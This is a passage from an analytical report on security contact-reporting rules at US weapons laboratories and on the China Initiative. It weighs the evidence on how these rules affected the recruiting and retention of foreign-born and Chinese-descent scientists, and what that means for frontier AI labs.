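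A memo of 17 August set out the duty for everyone with a clearance. According to the Associated Press (1999), it covered relationships with nationals of any listed country, including those that existed only online. The list included China, Taiwan, India, Israel, Cuba, North Korea and all the former Soviet republics. Ed Curran, the department's counterintelligence chief, defended the memo by saying that foreign agencies used romantic relationships every day to get secrets from American scientists.

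The detailed guidance covered even sexual encounters. *DOE's Close and Continuing Contact Rules*, a commentary by LASG, an activist group critical of Los Alamos, reproduces the text. Staff did not have to report a one-time sexual encounter if they expected no further contact and the other person had not asked about secrets. They always had to report a second encounter with the same person, even if they didn't know the person's name. LASG argued that nobody could tell where "close" began, so the safe course was to report everything. It added that a file full of reports would look bad, so the safest course was to avoid foreigners altogether. This describes well how a chilling effect could arise, but LASG gave no evidence of how many people behaved that way.

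In a covering memo, Richardson wrote that "foreign nationals" did not include any US citizen, whatever their heritage. Staff therefore did not have to report contact with a Chinese-American colleague, though that colleague still had to report contact with parents in Shanghai.

### How the department rewrote the rule

In March 2000 the Department of Energy's inspector general noted in *Follow-on Review of the Status of the U.S. Department of Energy's Counterintelligence* (2000) that parts of the July directives needed clarification and that officials were drafting a revision. The department then rewrote its reporting policy from scratch and reissued it, after feedback that staff did not understand which relationships they had to report. The new policy is undated, but the department revised the accompanying table of reportable contacts on 17 April 2001 (Department of Energy, 2001), so the policy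 had been reissued by then.

The Department of Energy's *Reportable Contacts FAQ* acknowledges that attempts to explain the policy "have resulted in confusion". It drops the phrase "close and continuing" and ends the duty to report contacts with family members.

| Contact | 1999 rule | Rule by April 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Parents living in a sensitive country | Report | No report |
| Close friend from a sensitive country with a green card | Report | No report |
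| Close friend from a sensitive country without a green card | Report | One initial report, then only if something changes |
| Business partner from a sensitive country without a green card | Report if the relationship is close | Report |
| Anyone who seeks classified information without authorization | Report | Report |

The exemptions lapsed at any sign that a foreign intelligence service was involved. The FAQ also covers some ordinary cases. An employee with a Chinese friend from graduate school, known for 20 years and living in the United States, had to file one report on her if the employee knew she had no green card. Parents did not have to report chatting with a foreign family at their children's soccer games, but a man who confided in a foreign friend about his failing marriage had to report the contact. The department told staff not to ask people about their citizenship when asking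 would be unnatural, and promised to delete any report that turned out to concern a green-card holder.

These changes helped foreign-born staff most. The hypothetical researcher from China had 25 relationships with Chinese citizens, ten of them with relatives. Exempting relatives leaves 15, and exempting green-card holders would remove several more. The researcher would still have far more to report than the US-born colleague, who had only two to begin with, but would no longer have to give a security officer their parents' names.

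The government-wide Directive 3 exempts neither relatives nor green-card holders, so a frontier lab that copied it would be adopting something closer to the Energy Department's 1999 rules. The department decided it could do without routine reports about family despite a serious espionage problem, but its cleared staff had already listed their relatives in background investigations.

### The Wen Ho Lee case

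Wen Ho Lee, a US citizen born in Taiwan, worked at the national laboratories for more than 20 years. In 1988, Hu Side, a senior Chinese weapons scientist, visited Lee's hotel room in Beijing and asked about the design of American warheads. Lee disclosed the meeting only when investigators questioned him a decade later. Los Alamos fired him in March 1999, partly for failing to report contacts with people from a sensitive country. Some duty to report therefore existed long before the 1999 rule, which extended it and made it much better known.

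In December 1999, prosecutors charged Lee with 59 counts of mishandling nuclear weapons data, over computer files he had copied rather than the meeting in Beijing. CBS News' *Wen Ho Lee Backlash At Weapons Labs* recounts that the government held him in solitary confinement for nine months, never charged him with espionage and eventually dropped all but one count. The Congressional Research Service's *China* (2006) reports that he pleaded guilty to that count on 13 September 2000 and that the judge apologised to him. A Justice Department review later called the FBI's investigation deeply flawed but rejected the claim that agents had singled Lee out because of his race.

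Anyone who followed the news in 1999 had seen a Chinese-American scientist lose his job, partly over a missed contact report, and then go to jail. The case probably changed how scientists saw the contact rule, since they might otherwise have considered a missed report a paperwork problem.

Suspicion inside the laboratories was high before the rule appeared. The Los Angeles Times' *Spy Scare Taints Labs' Atmosphere, Asian Americans Say*, from May 1999, describes complaints that two employees collected from colleagues and took to Richardson. In one, someone had wondered aloud whether an Asian-American employee got rich by selling secrets. In another, a manager had told an employee that "personal characteristics" would now affect career opportunities. The accounts were anonymous, but Richardson considered them generally true.

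### Refusals before the rule

The best evidence on recruiting comes from the Los Alamos Fellows, a group of 72 senior scientists at the laboratory, 14 of them born abroad. *Report on Foreign National Involvement at Los Alamos National Laboratory* (Wilhelmy, 1999) presents their case against restricting foreign scientists. It is dated 4 June 1999, almost six weeks before Richardson signed the contact rule.

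In February 1999, the laboratory selected its five top candidates for the Los Alamos Fellowships, prestigious postdoctoral posts funded by the director. All five were foreign nationals. Three, from Russia, China and India, turned the offers down, and the top two told their sponsors that the situation at the laboratory was the reason. These stated reasons are stronger evidence than the number of refusals alone, because excellent candidates often have other offers and some refusals were normal.

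The Fellows also listed individual losses. A Chinese chemist who had an offer of a permanent post went to the University of Pennsylvania because of the uncertainty for foreign nationals. A Russian physicist who wanted to stay went to the University of New Mexico because limits on spending for foreign nationals prevented the laboratory from hiring him. Some of the best mentors had stopped recruiting foreign postdocs because they could not promise them a future. The number of foreign recruits could therefore fall because the laboratory sought fewer of them, as well as because fewer candidates wanted to come.

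Much of the anxiety seems to have come from direct restrictions. Los Alamos had temporarily suspended foreign nationals, limited which buildings they could enter and kept some out of their own offices. The Fellows described the foreign staff as panicked, with many looking for other jobs even though few were in real danger of losing theirs. Some avoided any topic that might count as "sensitive" because nobody was sure what the word covered. The Fellows were arguing for a policy and had every reason to choose striking examples, but they also did the hiring.

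### The missing applicants of February 2000

The historian Iris Chang wrote that no Chinese graduate student at a university in China, Taiwan or the United States applied for Los Alamos's top postdoctoral fellowships in February 2000. Before the Lee case, she wrote, about half of the ten finalists would have been ethnic Chinese. No laboratory or government record seems to confirm either statement.

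The Fellows' figures make Chang's figure of half hard to accept. From December 1997, slightly more than half of the people selected for the most prestigious postdoctoral posts were not US citizens, but only 20 percent came from sensitive countries, which included Russia, India and Israel as well as China and Taiwan. For half of a typical group to be ethnic Chinese, many would have to have been Chinese Americans or citizens of places like Singapore. Chang's figure is still possible, because finalists and people selected are not quite the same group. Somebody may also have misreported "half foreign" as "half Chinese".

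The claim that no Chinese students applied is more plausible, because other evidence suggests that foreign applications fell sharply that winter. Between December 1997 and February 1999, 340 people applied for postdoctoral posts at Los Alamos, and 53 percent were foreign nationals. Daukantas reported in *Energy labs tighten up* (January 2000) that only three of the 56 applicants in December 1999 were foreign nationals. At the earlier rate there would have been about 30, a difference far too large to be chance.

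However, by then Congress had barred the three weapons laboratories from admitting citizens of sensitive countries beyond their public areas, starting on 4 November 1999, according to OpenJurist's copy of the statute, *50 USC 2652*. The ban was to last until 3 January 2000 or until the heads of the FBI and CIA and the department's counterintelligence director had certified the visitor programs as safe, whichever came later. The energy secretary could grant waivers case by case, and foreign staff already there could stay if they had passed a background review. Allen Hartford, a Los Alamos official, told Daukantas that the laboratory had stopped hiring foreign nationals in November. The ban would have given a student in Beijing little reason to apply for a job there in February, since they might not have been allowed into the building.

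The count of American applicants also rose, from roughly 32 per quarter in the earlier period, which covers about five quarters, to 53 in December 1999. A surge of American interest during a spy scandal seems unlikely. The two counts may have defined applicants differently, or laboratory scientists, who sponsored candidates, may have put forward more Americans once they could no longer bring in foreigners.

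Chang attributed the lack of Chinese applicants to an unofficial boycott, and supporters of Lee had urged people online not to apply. But the organised boycott came too late to affect the February application round. Democracy Now!'s *Downloading While Asian* dates the call from Asian Pacific Americans in Higher Education to March 2000 and the one from the Association for Asian American Studies to late May.

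### The boycott, the complaints and what the laboratories offered

Boycott organizers asked Asian-American scientists not to apply for jobs at the weapons laboratories, in protest at Lee's treatment. Many of these scientists were US citizens, whom the ban on foreign visitors did not affect. Any drop in their applications would be better evidence about how citizens with foreign ties respond to suspicion.

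Nobody seems to have published a count. Richard Mah, an associate director at Los Alamos, said in 2002 that the boycott had done a lot of damage to the laboratory's ability to hire Asian Americans, according to CBS News, citing a New York Times report. Mah was in a position to know and had no obvious reason to exaggerate a problem at his own laboratory, but his statement doesn't give the size of the loss.

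The task force that Richardson appointed in June 1999 also relied on impressions. The Department of Energy's *Richardson Releases Task Force Against Racial Profiling Report* (2000) reports that employees believed the atmosphere of distrust was hurting recruitment and retention. Task force members visited sites around the country and found confusion about how the new security measures treated foreign nationals and naturalised citizens. Richardson had addressed this point in his July memo, but that written assurance had not been enough. The task force also found that middle managers were less committed to the anti-discrimination policy than laboratory directors were.

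*Investigation Finds No Bias Against Asians in U.S. Labs* (Glanz, 2001) reported in April 2001 that the department's inspector general had found no unfair treatment in security clearances. But the investigation covered only four cases, because the department's ombudsman had refused to identify other people who had complained in confidence. Asian employees at Livermore had already filed a discrimination complaint with the state of California, and a class-action lawsuit on behalf of hundreds of them followed in March 2002.

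By that time the three laboratories were offering to change their hiring and promotion practices if the boycott ended. According to CBS News, the proposed agreement was about better chances of advancement for Asian-American scientists and fairer access to research opportunities. The CBS account does not mention contact reporting. The department had dropped family contacts from the rule at least 11 months earlier, but the boycott had continued.

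The boycott was still going on in June 2002. Scharfenberg (2002), in *UC professor again urges Asian Americans to abstain from working at Lawrence*, reports that its leader, the Berkeley professor Ling-chi Wang, planned to continue it but hoped to end it soon. No published figures seem to show when recruitment recovered or whether it returned to its earlier level.

Staffing totals don't show how the rule affected recruiting and retention. GAO's *DOE Weapons Laboratories* (2002), a report by Congress's audit office, found that the number of minority employees at the laboratories rose between 1995 and 2000, though not for every group at every site. Most of that period came before the rule, and "minority" includes Hispanic staff, who are numerous in New Mexico. The auditors also couldn't compare hiring rates because the data were incomplete. Total headcount changes slowly, so a laboratory could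 lose a year's best applicants with little effect on the total.

### How much the rule itself explains

Putting the events in order makes it easier to see what the contact rule could have caused.

| Date | Security measures and the Lee case | Recruiting |
|---|---|---|
| February 1998 | White House orders tighter counterintelligence | |
| February to June 1999 | Los Alamos fires Lee in March and restricts foreign staff | Three of five top fellowship candidates decline |
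| July and August 1999 | Department introduces the contact rule and proposes more polygraph tests | |
| November 1999 | Ban on visitors from sensitive countries begins | Los Alamos stops hiring foreign nationals |
| December 1999 | Prosecutors charge Lee | Three of 56 postdoctoral applicants are foreign |
| February 2000 | Lee is in jail | No Chinese applicants for top fellowships, according to Chang |
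| March to May 2000 | | Asian-American groups call the boycott |
| By April 2001 | Department exempts family contacts | Boycott continues |
| March 2002 | | Laboratories offer concessions |

The fellowship refusals came before the reporting rule, so the rule cannot have caused them unless candidates anticipated it. The collapse in foreign applications came after the rule, but also just after a ban that made it impossible to hire many of the applicants. The prosecution of Lee is enough to explain the boycott.

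The contact rule was also a small part of a large security program. The directives that contained it fulfilled one of 46 recommendations for improving counterintelligence, and the inspector general counted 36 of the 46 as implemented by February 2000. The Los Angeles Times' *UC Scientist Connected to China Leaks Is Fired* reports that the 1998 measures had already limited foreign visits and overseas travel by staff. The Department of Energy proposed wider polygraph testing on 18 August 1999, one day after the contact memo. A petition against polygraphs drew signatures from 466 weapons laboratory workers.

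Livermore also lost staff because of ordinary workplace problems. Douglass Post, who led a group of about 100 weapons scientists there, told Daukantas that he had recently lost five workers. One had waited 13 months for a clearance before leaving for the internet company Netscape. Post blamed low morale, delays in clearances and computer accounts, repeated security shutdowns and the pull of nearby Silicon Valley. Daukantas does not say whether the five were foreign-born, and a slow clearance would have frustrated a US-born scientist just as much.

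A bigger problem is that the recruiting figures mostly describe people who did not have to report their contacts. The August memo placed that duty on workers with clearances, who were nearly all US citizens. The fellowship candidates were largely foreign nationals who would have worked in the open, unclassified parts of the laboratory. For them, the main effect of the rule was that colleagues might have to report them. This could be unpleasant, since a cleared scientist might hesitate to invite a Chinese postdoc to dinner if it meant filling out a form, and the postdoc would presumably notice. But having to report one's own relatives and friends is a different burden. It fell on Chinese-American weapons scientists and others like them, and there are no public figures on how many of them left or stayed away because of it.

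The rule still probably did some harm. The department admitted that it confused people, and the task force found that unclear treatment of naturalised citizens was making staff anxious. Together with the Lee case, the rule gave Asian-American employees a concrete reason to worry about ordinary friendships, and it may well have contributed to some decisions to leave. But the evidence is also consistent with the rule alone having almost no effect on recruiting. The missing applicants of February 2000 were mostly the result of a hiring ban rather than contact reporting.

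A better comparison at the time would have been between foreign applications at Oak Ridge, in Tennessee, and at Lawrence Berkeley. The ban on visitors applied only to the three weapons laboratories. The July directives also covered other Energy Department sites, including Oak Ridge, but largely exempted seven laboratories that did no classified work, including Berkeley. If applications had fallen at Oak Ridge but not at Berkeley, the July directives would have been a more likely cause, although they also introduced new checks on visitors. Nobody seems to have published this comparison.

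### Differences from an AI lab

Weapons scientists had chosen a job with strict secrecy rules. They had applied for clearances and given investigators years of personal history before anyone asked them to report friendships. David Cooper, a senior manager at Livermore, told Daukantas that people either understood the restrictions or did not come to work there. Those most likely to object to a contact-reporting duty had presumably gone elsewhere already. AI researchers have not been selected in this way, so more of them might object to the same duty.

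The lighter penalties at AI companies, by contrast, are a reason to expect reporting duties to deter fewer researchers there than at the weapons laboratories. Cleared staff at Los Alamos worked under federal secrecy law, took polygraph tests and had watched the government jail a colleague. A researcher who forgets to tell an AI company about a cousin risks a reprimand or perhaps dismissal, but normally not prosecution. This difference could matter less if the company passed its files to the government, particularly to Chinese-born researchers who remember the later federal prosecutions of academics.

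Citizenship matters even more to the comparison with frontier AI labs. Los Alamos could employ 459 foreign nationals because it kept them out of classified work, and the reporting duty fell mainly on citizens who did that work. At a frontier AI lab, foreign nationals help build the most valuable systems. A Chinese researcher there would have to report friends and family, and under a rule like the one from 1999, colleagues with clearances or sensitive jobs would also have to report the researcher. No group at the weapons laboratories was clearly subject to both kinds of reporting.

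A scientist who wanted to design nuclear weapons in the United States could not escape the rule by moving from Los Alamos to Livermore, because the same department ran both. An AI researcher could escape a similar duty by joining a competitor, unless all the leading labs adopted it together. The Fellows linked two departing scientists' destinations to the restrictions, and both were American universities, so the scientists left the weapons program but stayed in the country. Chinese employers compete much more strongly for AI researchers now than they did for weapons scientists in 1999.

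## The China Initiative and scientists of Chinese descent

Between 2018 and 2022, US prosecutors charged some university researchers with crimes over forms on which they had to list their foreign ties. The charges were part of the China Initiative, a Justice Department program against Chinese espionage and technology theft. Unlike weapons scientists, most university researchers had not chosen a job with secrecy rules.

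Researchers prosecuted under the China Initiative could go to prison, a penalty no employer can impose for breaking a contact-reporting duty. The program is still the best-studied case of researchers fearing that a disclosure form will be used as evidence against them. Many scientists of Chinese descent said they felt unsafe and had thought of leaving the United States. Far fewer left, and it is hard to tell how many of them did so because of the program.

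### Prosecutions over disclosure forms

The Justice Department launched the China Initiative on 1 November 2018, according to Skadden's *DOJ steps back from China Initiative* (2022). Jeff Sessions, then the attorney general, said the threat now extended to universities and research institutions, according to Thorp's *The China Initiative must end* (2022). The department could point to real cases, and Olsen (2022), in *Countering Nation-State Threats*, the speech that ended the program, mentions four recent espionage prosecutions involving China and thefts ranging from semiconductor technology to seeds developed for making drugs.

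Prosecutors charged 162 people in 77 cases, according to an MIT Technology Review count cited in *Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn, Glennon and colleagues, 2024). About two dozen of the defendants were academic scientists. Prosecutors usually accused them of failing to disclose a relationship with a Chinese institution when applying for a federal grant. Most of the academic cases had little to do with stolen secrets.

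Applicants for federal grants generally have to list their other funding and their positions at other institutions, including foreign ones. The agency can then check whether another funder is already paying for the same work. An omission may be an honest mistake or a breach of the grant rules. It can also be a crime if the applicant knowingly left out something that could have affected the agency's decision.

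The best-known defendant was Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The FBI arrested him in January 2021 in a case involving his 2017 submission to the Energy Department, according to Asia Times. His laboratory closed and his research group broke up. Prosecutors dropped all charges a year later. Chen made the submission before the China Initiative began, so he could not have known how prosecutors would later treat it.

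The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, ran a parallel campaign. In August 2018 its director asked US universities in a letter to look into undisclosed foreign funding. *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) reports that by July 2021 the known cases involved 214 scientists at 93 institutions, and that 90 percent concerned China. Some of these scientists lost their grants or jobs, but criminal investigations were rare. The NIH campaign is closer than the China Initiative to what an AI lab might do, because universities took part in the inquiries and the usual penalty was professional.

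The Justice Department ended the China Initiative in February 2022 after losing several high-profile cases against scientists, according to Roll Call's *Justice Department expands effort to tackle tech enabled threats* (2022). Olsen, who led the department's national security division, maintained that genuine security concerns had driven its work. But he accepted that grouping cases under a "China" label had made the department appear to apply a lower standard to people with ties to China. He also worried that the loss of trust would alienate the communities that the Chinese government targets.

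Olsen promised closer supervision of academic cases. Prosecutors would weigh the evidence of intent, the importance of the omission and its connection to national or economic security, and would consider civil or administrative penalties instead of criminal ones. New White House guidance asked funding agencies to let researchers correct earlier disclosures, and a voluntary correction would count against prosecuting the researcher.

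### Counting the scientists who left

*Caught in the crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2023, Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences) is the most-cited evidence on departures. No government agency records when a scientist emigrates, so the researchers inferred moves from the addresses on more than 200 million scientific papers. They searched for authors with any of 832 common Chinese surnames, then selected those whose first paper carried a US address and who later stopped using US addresses and published from another country. They dated each departure to the year of the scientist's first paper after the last one with a US address.

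This method includes people of Chinese descent whatever their citizenship, including some born in the United States. It misses people who changed their surname, often women after marriage, and anyone who stopped publishing. The publishing gap matters for AI because a researcher who joins a secretive company may disappear from the data without leaving the country.

Between 2010 and 2021, 19,955 scientists of Chinese descent left the United States, according to *Reverse Brain Drain?*, a summary of the published paper by the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions. Annual departures rose from 900 to 2,621 over that period, and the share of scientists who went to mainland China or Hong Kong rose from 48 to 67 percent.

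The summary also states that departures increased by 75 percent after the China Initiative began. Chemistry World quotes the paper's supplement, which describes a departure rate 75 percent higher "in the last three years". This most likely means that average yearly departures in 2019–2021 were 75 percent above the average for 2010–2018. Given the total, that would be roughly 1,400 a year in the earlier period and 2,450 a year in the later one. Such a comparison would show a large increase even if departures had kept rising at their old pace.

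### Did the program cause the increase?

*Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the paper, gives counts of moves to China by year and field. These counts are somewhat lower than the published ones, but they show the trend before 2018.

| Scientists who moved from the US to China | 2012 | 2015 | 2018 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering and computer science | 85 | 110 | 196 | 298 |
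| Mathematics and physical science | 193 | 279 | 416 | 639 |
| Life science | 192 | 294 | 393 | 478 |
| Social science and other fields | 20 | 32 | 57 | 75 |
| **Total** | **490** | **715** | **1,062** | **1,490** |
| Increase over three years | | 46% | 49% | 40% |

The number of moves to China rose by 428 in the three years after 2018, compared with 347 in the three years before, but the percentage increase was smaller. Whether the China Initiative appears to have had an effect therefore depends on whether one expects the earlier trend to have continued in absolute or percentage terms.

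There were 3,878 moves to China in 2019–2021, about 300 more than the 3,580 or so predicted by extending the 2010–2018 trend as a straight line. If moves had instead kept growing by about 14 percent a year, as they did between 2010 and 2018, there would have been about 4,170, or about 300 more than the actual number. The straight line alone would have put the 2019–2021 average 75 percent above the earlier one, so an increase of that size is poor evidence that anything changed in 2018.

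*More Chinese scientists in America are going back home* (2019) describes a separate count that also rose before the program began. More than 4,500 scientists left the United States for China in 2017, nearly twice as many as in 2010. That count is several times larger than Xie's for the same year, presumably because it includes people who did not begin their careers in America.

The number of people who could leave was also growing. *Recent insights into the impact of geopolitical tensions* (2024) traces 1,078 computer science professors of Chinese descent at US universities and finds that their number grew by about 10 percent a year after 2000. If the whole population of Chinese-descent scientists had grown that fast, departures would have risen from 900 in 2010 to about 2,570 in 2021, close to the actual 2,621, without any individual becoming more likely to leave. However, the 10 percent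 rate is probably too high, because a count of current professors omits those who have already left or retired. A proper test would divide each year's departures by the number of Chinese-descent scientists then working in the United States.

China was also becoming a better place to do research. In 2006 its government began large programs to recruit scientists from abroad, and research budgets grew quickly. Data on where scientists moved support this explanation. The published shares imply that moves to China roughly quadrupled between 2010 and 2021, from about 430 to 1,760, while moves to all other countries rose from about 470 to 860. Scientists who only wanted to escape American prosecutors could have gone to Canada or Singapore, though those driven out by fear might well choose China anyway, because they have family there and may already have colleagues.

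The pandemic makes the last two years especially hard to interpret. Moves to China barely rose in 2020 and then jumped in 2021, which accounts for about 70 percent of the excess over the straight-line trend. Some people who moved in 2021 may have meant to go in 2020 but could not travel. The data also end in December 2021, so someone who published one paper from China that year and later returned to a US university would count as having left. Others had moved but had not yet published from their new address, which would make the count too low.

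The pattern by field also weakens the case that disclosure inquiries drove scientists out. Life scientists were the main targets of the NIH campaign, yet their moves to China rose by only 22 percent between 2018 and 2021, compared with 52 percent in engineering and computer science. However, the slowdown was among junior life scientists, while departures of experienced ones increased after 2019. It remains plausible that the inquiries drove out some senior researchers, who hold most of the large grants and had more to fear.

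### How afraid were the professors?

Xie and colleagues also worked with the Asian American Scholar Forum, a group founded in response to Gang Chen's arrest, on an online survey that ran from December 2021 to March 2022. They analysed answers from 1,304 researchers of Chinese descent at US universities, nearly all of them professors.

The headline figure, 72 percent who did not feel safe as academic researchers, combines 51 percent who felt unsafe and 21 percent who were unsure, according to the 2022 version. Sixty-one percent had thought about leaving the United States. Among those who had held a federal grant, 45 percent wanted to avoid applying for more, or about 34 percent of the whole sample. Meanwhile, 89 percent wanted to contribute to American leadership in science.

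The most useful result for contact reporting comes from the 445 people who meant to avoid federal grants. Of these, 84 percent said they feared legal liability for mistakes in forms and disclosures, more than the roughly two-thirds who worried that working with Chinese researchers or institutions would bring them under suspicion.

People who had reason to worry were more likely to answer. The forum asked its members and 11 Chinese-American professional associations to pass the survey on, and nobody knows how many people received it. Respondents also knew what the survey was for. The researchers warn that both problems probably make the harm look greater than it was.

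One of two earlier surveys, both from mid-2021, approached 927 members of Asian and Chinese faculty associations at five universities, and 32 percent responded. Of those who responded, about 71 percent felt unsafe or were unsure, almost the same as in the forum's survey. But only 32 percent had thought about moving to Asia, compared with nearly half in the forum's survey. The finding about fear seems fairly solid, while the share who considered leaving depends more on who answered.

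The other survey included scientists without Chinese surnames for comparison. Half of the Chinese scientists reported considerable fear of government surveillance, compared with 12 percent of the others. Only about 7 percent of the people invited took part, but the survey went to both groups, so the low response rate is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

Engineers and computer scientists, the respondents most like AI researchers, were the most likely to report fear of conducting research, with about twice the odds of mathematicians and physical scientists. But they were no more likely to have considered leaving the country. Assistant professors were more likely than full professors to have considered leaving, perhaps because they had less to give up.

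None of these surveys tracked whether respondents later moved. If 61 percent of all Chinese-descent scientists had been about to leave, Xie's data would include far more than 2,621 departures a year. More than twice that many Chinese students earned US doctorates in science and engineering in 2020. Most leading AI researchers of Chinese origin also stayed, including 87 of the 100 whom the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2025) traced.

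Some evidence suggests that fear changed the behavior of scientists who stayed. Applications to the National Science Foundation, another large federal funder, fell by 17 percent between 2011 and 2020, and by 28 percent among Asian American scientists. But most of that period came before the China Initiative, so the program can explain only part of the difference.

### Comparisons with other scientists

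Two studies make a better attempt to isolate the effect of tensions between the United States and China. Both compare a group that the tensions should have affected with one they should have affected less, before and after tensions rose. This comparison cancels out anything that affects both groups equally, such as a general fall in research funding.

Jia and colleagues studied 35,140 senior life scientists in the United States who had published with someone in China between 2010 and 2014. The comparison group was 78,086 researchers who had collaborated abroad but not with China. The two groups' output followed similar trends until 2018. Afterwards, the scientists with ties to China published about 2 percent fewer papers in medicine and life science than expected, and those papers received about 10 percent fewer citations. The decline began in 2019, before the pandemic.

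The fall in citations may reflect other scientists' reluctance to cite these authors rather than worse research. Fear apparently spread well beyond the people and institutions under investigation. The 214 scientists in the known NIH cases equal less than 1 percent of the affected group, and researchers at universities with publicly reported investigations fared no worse than those elsewhere. This pattern suggests that one frontier lab's harsh treatment of an employee could hurt recruiting at its competitors too.

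Asian and non-Asian scientists with ties to China had similar overall citation losses, though Asian scientists lost more on work funded by the NIH or Chinese sources. So the harm extended beyond people of Chinese descent. A contact-reporting duty could likewise affect an American-born researcher with many collaborators in Beijing, though such researchers are rarer.

The study found tentative signs that scientists with ties to China became more likely to leave the United States after 2018, but the share who left was small. Interviews with 12 scientists suggest how the other losses arose. Some said that continuing to work with Chinese colleagues while taking federal money was legal but risky, because any reporting mistake might attract intense scrutiny. They also had to keep asking university administrators what the current rules were. Several gave up projects in China or changed the direction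 of their research. A count of departures would miss almost all of this chilling effect on lawful work.

Flynn and colleagues looked at people earlier in their careers, so their study is more relevant to hiring. They used CVs that researchers had posted on ORCID, a public database, and inferred ethnicity from names. One sample contained about 129,000 people worldwide who had started doctorates in science or engineering, and another contained about 51,000 graduates of US institutions who had taken their first jobs.

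After 2015, the chance that an ethnically Chinese doctoral student would enroll in the United States fell by 3.5 percentage points relative to other students. That is a 15 percent drop from the enrollment rate for all students in the sample, which was about 23 percent. The chance that an ethnically Chinese graduate of a US institution would take a first job in the United States fell by 3.6 points. That is a 4 percent drop, since about nine in ten graduates stayed.

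The two effects are almost the same size in percentage points, but for an employer a 15 percent drop in recruits is serious, while a 4 percent drop in retention may be hard to notice. The effect on enrollment was larger among students from top Chinese universities, at 5.8 points, and close to zero among ethnically Chinese students who already had an American degree. Students who already know the country may be harder to frighten away, and they may also find it easier to get a visa.

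Prospective students who stayed away became more likely to enroll in other English-speaking countries, and the study found no increase in enrollment in China. This makes it less likely that better Chinese universities explain the result. The result differs from Xie's finding that departing scientists increasingly went to China, but prospective doctoral students have different options from professors with offers from Beijing.

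It is hard to judge the China Initiative from this study because the decline began in 2016, two years before the program. Flynn and colleagues therefore attribute the decline to rising general tension, including hostile political rhetoric and early investigations. Visa restrictions from 2018 onward are another possible cause. The researchers argue that restrictions on Chinese citizens cannot fully explain the decline, because enrollment also fell among ethnically Chinese students with earlier degrees from outside China. But some of those students were probably Chinese citizens who had gone abroad for college, which weakens the argument.

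### From 2022 to 2026

Ending the program did not quickly restore trust. Junming Huang, one of Xie's co-authors, told Physics World that attitudes had taken about a year to change after the program began and would take longer to recover (*Survey finds a third of Chinese scientists in the US feel unwelcome*). The NIH inquiries continued for years. *Pandora's Box* reports that the agency's director, Monica Bertagnolli, eventually acknowledged that government actions had created a difficult climate for Asian researchers, who might feel targeted.

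In September 2024 the House of Representatives passed a bill to create a program similar to the China Initiative under another name, but the bill lapsed when that Congress ended. Times Higher Education's *Top scientists lead growing exodus of Chinese academics from US* (2026) reports that the second Trump administration has increased scrutiny of China and made research funding less certain. It quotes a professor who believes these changes have sped up departures, but it does not mention a revived prosecution program.

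Newer data also suggest that the United States keeps a smaller share of Chinese scientists than it used to. More than nine in ten Chinese citizens who earned US science and engineering doctorates in the early 2000s were still in the country five years later. That rate had slowly fallen to about 83 percent by 2023, according to *China's Scientific Rise Is Increasingly Fueled by Scientists Coming Home*, from the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions.

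A recent survey of Chinese students in science and engineering suggests much weaker retention. According to ICAS's *Coming Home*, about half intended to stay and half planned to go back, compared with a stay rate of 87 percent a decade earlier. But the 87 percent figure covers new doctorate recipients, who are more likely to stay than students in general. The size of the change is uncertain without answers to the same question from the same kind of student in both periods.

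### How a lab's form would differ

Researchers would report much the same information on a lab's contact form as on a grant form, and they could make the same kinds of mistakes. An AI engineer might forget to list a former classmate, just as a professor might forget to list an unpaid title at a Chinese university. So the fear of honest mistakes, which 84 percent of the researchers avoiding grants reported, could plausibly carry over to a lab.

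Scientists had filled in grant disclosures for years before prosecutors began to treat omissions as possible crimes in 2018. This suggests that disclosure forms cause much less fear when they don't carry a severe penalty. Omissions on a private company's form, unlike those on a federal grant application, are not normally false statements to the government.

Forty-two percent of the survey's respondents had received a disclosure inquiry from their own university in the previous two years. After Xie and colleagues adjusted for fear and other characteristics, these respondents were no more likely than other respondents to consider leaving or to avoid grants. This is mildly reassuring for a lab that wants to ask its staff about foreign ties. However, if inquiries affected people by making them afraid, adjusting for fear could hide that effect. The inquiries also probably ranged from routine emails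 to formal investigations.

Professors could also avoid the risk without changing jobs by no longer applying for federal grants and looking for other funding, although many depended on federal money. A lab researcher would have a similar choice only if the reporting duty were limited to certain projects. Under a company-wide rule, researchers could avoid the form only by resigning or never joining. The 45 percent who wanted to avoid grants are therefore a better guide to how many researchers might decline sensitive projects than to how many might quit, and the figure is probably too high even as an estimate of those who might decline projects.

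Gang Chen's case would probably worry researchers even at a lab with lenient rules, because someone who reports a friendship in 2027 cannot know who will run the company or the Justice Department in 2031. A lab could promise not to punish people who correct an old form, much as Olsen did for grant applicants. It could also delete reports after a fixed period, so that future investigators would have less to find. No study seems to have tested whether either measure makes researchers more willing to report.

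## Experiments on how people respond to control and monitoring

At the weapons laboratories and under the China Initiative, disclosure rules came with hiring bans, firings or prosecutions, so it is hard to tell what effect the rules had on their own. An experiment can change one measure and hold everything else constant. Experiments on control at work show that some people take it as a sign of distrust and respond by doing less, but the effect is often small and varies between studies. Very few of these experiments can show who would resign, and none seems to have tested a contact-reporting duty.

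### A game about control

The best-known experiment is *The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006), by the economists Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld. Two strangers played the roles of worker and employer. The worker started with 120 points and could give any number to the employer, who received double that amount. A worker who gave 20 points kept 100, and the employer got 40.

Before the worker chose, the employer decided whether to impose a minimum. In the main version, a controlled worker had to give at least 10 points, while an uncontrolled one could choose to give nothing. Workers stated what they would give in each case before learning the employer's decision, so Falk and Kosfeld could compare two answers from the same person.

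Workers gave an average of 23.0 points when the employer left them free and 17.5 when the employer imposed a minimum. The employer received two points for each point given, so imposing the minimum reduced the employer's average income from 46 points to 35. If workers cared only about money, it would have raised that income from zero to 20. Falk and Kosfeld also tested a lower and a higher minimum with other participants.

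| Minimum the employer could impose | Average given without control | Average given under control |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 25.1 | 12.2 |
| 10 points | 23.0 | 17.5 |
| 20 points | 26.7 | 25.4 |

Control forced selfish workers to give something, but it also led many of the more generous ones to give less. When asked, most of the workers who reacted badly said they saw control as a signal of distrust and a limit on their freedom to choose.

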